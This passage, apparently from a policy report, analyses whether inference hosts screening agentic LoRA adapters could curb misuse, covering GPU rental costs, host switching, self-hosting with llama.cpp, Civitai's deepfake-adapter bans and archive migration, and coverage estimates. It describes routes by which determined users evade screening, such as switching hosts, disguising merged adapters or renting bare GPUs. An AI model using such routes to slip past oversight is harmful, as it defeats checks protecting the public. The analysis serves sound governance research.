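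Buying a GPU is expensive compared with renting one. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) reports that an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, now costs about $3,399, more than twice its price in 2023. One card is enough for the 8-billion-weight agent. The 70-billion-weight agent would need three, or about $10,200, which would pay for 315 days of continuous A100 rental. A user can instead keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, but the agent would run slowly. The processor has to read all 35 gigabytes for each token, so a desktop that reads 80 gigabytes a second would write about two tokens a second. An agent that wrote 10,000 tokens would take well over an hour, plus the time needed to process its input.

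### The break-even point

Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour and a host charges $0.20 per million tokens. Renting the GPU is cheaper only above 2 / 0.20 = 10 million tokens an hour, or about 2,800 a second. That equals 100 agent runs of 100,000 tokens each hour. A single agent that finished one such run every five minutes would use 1.2 million tokens an hour.

The break-even point moves a lot with the host's price. Saturn Cloud's *Inference Provider Comparison Report* found hosts charging between $0.12 and $1.05 per million tokens for the same Llama 3.3 70B model in mid-2026. With an H100 at $2.73 an hour, a customer would need about 23 million tokens an hour to beat the cheapest host and 2.6 million to beat the dearest. Saturn Cloud also cites estimates that engineering work multiplies the GPU bill by three to five, though it sells software for that work. A factor of three would raise the break-even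 point in the $2 example to 30 million tokens an hour. (Saturn Cloud's own figure for a group of eight H100s, 90 to 110 million tokens a month, is a thousand times too low. At its price of $0.16 per million, the $15,000 monthly rent would buy about 94 billion tokens.)

Ordinary customers will stay with a host because it costs less. A company with 200 agent runs a day uses 20 million tokens daily, which cost $4 at the host and $48 on a GPU rented around the clock. It will probably put up with a screening test that takes an hour. If the test wrongly flags its adapter, it will look for another host before it considers running a server.

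A person who expects the screening host to refuse them has no reason to compare $4 with $48, and only has to decide whether the alternative is worth its total cost. Suppose they want 20 agent runs in one evening, using two million tokens. The host would charge $0.40, while four hours on an H100 would cost about $11. That is 27 times as expensive, but $11 will deter almost nobody. Running a trillion-weight model for four hours would cost about $87. Cost becomes a barrier mainly for sustained use. Running eight H100s for a month costs nearly $16,000, which is too much for most individuals but not for a well-funded criminal group.

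The move to dedicated machines also makes it easier for customers to leave a host. Saturn Cloud puts a dedicated H100 at $5.49 to $6.49 an hour at Together AI and about $7 at Fireworks AI, more than twice the price of a bare H100 at Massed Compute. A customer whose adapter already needs a dedicated deployment would save money on hardware immediately by renting a bare H100 instead. The only reason to pay the host's higher price is to avoid the work of running the deployment.

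### Skill and remaining oversight

A customer whose adapter is refused can most easily take it to another host. None of the six upload guides described earlier mentions a behavioural test, so if one company began screening, the other five might well accept what it refused. Most such services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so switching can be as simple as uploading the file again and changing an address and a key in the customer's program. Other companies, such as RunPod and Modal, run whatever software package a customer supplies and charge by the second, with no charge between requests. They offer much of a host's convenience but have less reason to know that the customer is using an adapter.

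| Alternative | Hardware or token cost of 20 runs with a 70-billion-weight model | Skill | Who could still notice or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that doesn't screen | $0.24 to $2.10 if serverless | Upload a file and change an address | The new host, which has the file and the text but doesn't test them |
| Rented GPU | about $11 for four hours | Install and run serving software | The rental company, which knows the account and the hours but not the model |
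| Own hardware | about $10,200 once, then electricity | The same, plus building the machine | Only the services the agent acts on |

Running a model has also become much easier. Lee and colleagues studied llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on a user's own computer, by examining 7,681 changes accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Llama.cpp first supported one family of models on ordinary processors and now supports 104 families and 17 kinds of hardware interface. Ollama and LM Studio build on it, so a user may only have to choose a model from a list.

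Users of the program don't need a host, but many still depend on Hugging Face, which runs the hub where most people find open models. In February 2026, Hugging Face hired the program's founder and core team. Its staff had already contributed the script that converts models from the hub's format and an option that downloads them directly. Companies that publish models do little of the work needed to make them run in the program. For the typical model family, the owner had contributed none of the necessary changes.

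Removing an adapter from Hugging Face's hub would make it harder to find and use. People who only know how to download from the hub would probably give up. But llama.cpp will still run a file that is already on the user's disk, and its licence lets anyone copy the code and develop it without Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues consider open AI's dependence on the company a problem, and want regulators to investigate it and governments to fund independent maintenance. If those policies succeeded, removing a file from one hub would be even less effective.

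The largest models remain harder to serve. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and modifying them takes so much computing power and expertise that misuse will be concentrated among well-resourced groups. That is plausible for modification, but anyone with a payment card can rent eight H100s for $22 an hour, so expertise is probably a bigger obstacle to serving than computing power. Tse and colleagues also point out that a professional team can modify a model once and publish the result, so low-skilled users don't have to modify it themselves.

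### What happened to image adapters

People who make pictures with AI have shared adapters on a large scale for years, and several websites have tried to remove some of them. An image adapter typically teaches a model one person's face, one character or one style. In May 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 public model variants made to depict identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were LoRA adapters on Civitai, a site where people share image models and pay to generate pictures with them. Of the 2,000 variants the study examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Many of the descriptions hinted at sexual use, though Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual images of real people.

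Payment companies forced Civitai to adopt a stricter policy. In April 2025, the site banned content showing incest, self-harm and some fetishes, and stopped users from earning money on depictions of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Despite these changes, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would lose card payments from 23 May. On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, even innocent ones, because prospective payment partners required it. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A similar site, Tensor.Art, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, and 404 Media's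 *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described creators as running out of easy places to go.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and its users organised on Discord, a chat service, to save as many as they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. If that count covers the same kind of model as the 35,000, about one in seven reappeared there. Those models could account for a much larger share of use, since people probably saved the popular ones first.

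In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) followed a broader group of models across eight sites until May 2026. They found 23,947 models that advertised something at least one site prohibits or restricts, and 22,806 of these were LoRA adapters. The total overstates the danger, because it includes many adapters for copyrighted cartoon characters and counts every version and copy separately. It also misses models whose descriptions hide their purpose.

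On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first set of new rules, a large number of these models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. Every model Wang and colleagues found on the archive was a copy from another site, so although they call this a migration, the archive's users may have copied the files in bulk without the creators doing anything. Creators also kept uploading such models to Civitai, with 451 in April and 446 in May. Of the 8,318 models on the archive, 997 were still available for anyone to download after Civitai had removed them.

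The archive matters to people who make abusive images. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a forum where users ask each other for fake sexual images of real people. The posts and the guides they linked to led to 1,451 sexually explicit models, and 98.7% of the links to those models went through the archive. Other sites had deleted 63.0% of these models, about 900, at least once, but people could still get them.

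It is harder to show that the ban moved users elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of adapters, models and guides on the same forum rose briefly in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban, and suggests "possible displacement". But the data start on 9 June, after the ban, so they provide no baseline from before it. The study also found that most requests for images went unanswered, so people who couldn't make the images themselves often didn't get them, even though the tools were a few links away.

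Nobody knows how much abuse the ban prevented. Wang and colleagues classified 935 models as depicting real people, far fewer than the 35,000 of a year earlier. Openly labelled models may have become rare, or a keyword search may have missed most of them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025, since updated) reports that a May 2026 search of Civitai and Hugging Face returned over 29,000 models, but the search terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also match many harmless ones. The evidence that banned files survive is much stronger than the evidence about how many people still use them.

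### How agentic adapters differ

Agentic adapters would be easier to control than image adapters in some respects, because running and training them requires more hardware. SDXL, a popular image model, needs about 8 gigabytes of GPU memory according to Cui and colleagues, so many gaming computers can run it. A capable agent may need 60 gigabytes or several hundred. Hawkins and colleagues found that an image adapter could be trained on as few as 20 pictures in 15 minutes with a 24-gigabyte card, while Surge AI used 64 high-end processors for reinforcement learning. Many people who want an agentic adapter will therefore need a company's machines, at least for training.

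Agentic adapters may also lose their value sooner than image adapters. Many image users still work with SDXL, which dates from 2023, and can keep using adapters made for it. An agentic adapter works only with its base model, and a newer model may soon outperform that pairing without any adapter, as Qwen3.6-27B outperformed the adapted Qwen3-30B-A3B on software problems. An archive of old agentic adapters would therefore be less useful than an archive of face adapters.

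Other differences favour people trying to avoid control. Image adapters often carry the name of the person they depict, because their makers want others to find them. Wang and colleagues identified harmful models almost entirely from such descriptions, but an agentic adapter for stealing files could have the same description as one for sorting them. Thousands of image adapters exist because each one covers a different person, whereas a group planning fraud might need only one agentic adapter and could use it without listing it publicly.

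The law can also draw a clearer line around images. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that a 2026 law in England and Wales makes it a crime to create or supply image generators intended for producing sexual images of children, but doesn't cover tools that are merely capable of it. Even for images, they consider deciding whether a model is specialised for abuse an unsolved technical problem. An agentic adapter's intended use may appear only in the customer's instructions, so payment companies would also find it much harder to specify which agentic adapters they wanted removed.

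Users can replace both kinds of adapter with other methods. Cui and colleagues found that video models can animate a single photograph, which reduces the need to train an adapter on a person's face. Written instructions can give an agent some of what an adapter would add.

### An estimate of coverage

A rough calculation shows how much harmful use a screening host might detect. It multiplies three shares:

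coverage = share of harmful use on screening hosts × share the hosts can examine × detection rate

Suppose 30% of harmful use stays on hosts that screen, and these hosts can examine 80% of it. The rest involves adapters that customers have merged and disguised, or run in protected hardware. Suppose also that the hosts' test catches 20% of what they examine, about the rate for the standard benchmark in the auditing study. Coverage is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.048, or about 5% of harmful use. Nobody has measured the first two shares, so the table varies each input.

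| Assumption | On screening hosts | Can examine | Detected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| Most hosts screen | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.6% |
| Most harmful users leave | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| Hosts can examine everything | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.0% |
| More customers hide adapters | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0% |
| Full audit with training data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 13.4% |
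| Questions only | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.3% |
| All three favourable | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 34% |
| All three unfavourable | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.07% |

Better detection could raise coverage the most. A perfect test would multiply coverage by five, while examining every adapter would raise it by only a quarter. But the inputs affect each other. If a full audit drove away enough customers to cut the share on screening hosts from 30% to 11%, coverage would return to about 5%.

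Coverage measures the share of harmful use that a host detects. The host prevents less than that, because some people whose adapters it refuses run them elsewhere. If 70% do, a host with 4.8% coverage prevents only 1.4% of harmful use, though its refusals might still delay the people who move or make them pay more.

### Careless and determined users

An average doesn't distinguish people who would change their plans to avoid a test from people who wouldn't. The second group includes customers who unknowingly downloaded a backdoored adapter, customers whose training accidentally weakened the model's refusals, and customers who try something harmful with whatever service is easiest.

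Suppose half of harmful use comes from careless users and half from determined ones. Half of the careless use stays on screening hosts, which can examine 90% of it and detect 30% of what they examine, so they detect 13.5% of all careless use. Only 10% of the determined use stays on these hosts. They can examine 70% of it but detect just 5% of what they examine, because determined users prepare for the test, so they detect 0.35% of all determined use. Overall, the hosts detect about 7% of harmful use, and careless users account for 97% of the cases detected.

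If each determined use does ten times as much harm as a careless one, the hosts would detect about 1.5% of the harm. A host could report many refusals every month and still have almost no effect on the most serious cases.

Protecting careless users is still worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that the content filters developers release with open models similarly help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people, even though anyone can switch them off. The institute also notes that withdrawing a model from download can slow its spread, even though existing copies remain.

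### Checks beyond the host

Public model-sharing sites could catch many copies before they reach any host. Wang and colleagues traced the archive's links to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face, which only 424 accounts had uploaded, so acting against a few hundred accounts could affect much of the collection. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so moderators who rely on descriptions and user reports would miss them. Wang and colleagues propose that sites share digests of the files they ban. This would catch only exact copies, but people who preserve an archive usually want exact copies. In one case, two repositories appeared to hold the same 9,982 files.

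Sharing digests would work only among sites willing to cooperate, and the archive has no published removal procedure. Repository operators also cannot see private exchanges. Mai and colleagues warn that download counts and other public signals disappear when models move to file-sharing sites, closed forums or messaging apps.

Companies that train adapters could check them earlier, while they still have the data that made the full audit much better than a benchmark. Wang and colleagues recommend that training platforms examine the data and the finished model before its public release. This seems more promising for agentic adapters than for image adapters, because fewer people can train agentic adapters at home. These checks would miss groups that rent their own GPUs.

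GPU rental companies can close an account after a complaint, but they can't tell whether a student or a fraudster is using an H100 rented for four hours. Identity checks on every small rental would affect a huge number of ordinary customers, and people could still rent privately owned machines through marketplaces or buy a GPU.

Payment companies got Civitai to change its rules within weeks. They could put the same pressure on hosts that refuse to screen adapters, but not on somebody who runs one at home. Their methods are also crude, since Civitai had to remove harmless pictures of real people along with abusive ones, and the people affected had no public process for objecting.

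The services an agent acts on are better placed than anyone else to check its actions, because the agent has to reach them wherever its model runs. In the earlier example, the host couldn't tell whether the account ending 5521 belonged to Harlow Paper, but the customer's bank could compare the name with the account, hold a first payment to a new recipient, or ask a person to confirm it. An email provider can limit how many messages a new account sends, and a company can require a second approval before anyone deletes its records. These checks work the same way for a hosted agent, a self-hosted agent and a dishonest employee, and don't require inspecting an adapter.

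The services an agent uses also vary in how well they check for misuse. A bank has staff who look for fraud and legal reasons to do so, while a small company with an unpatched server may have no checks. Each service sees only its own part of a task, so an agent that gathers personal details from one site, writes messages through a second and collects money through a third may look ordinary to all of them. If a host had served the agent, the whole conversation would have passed through its machines.
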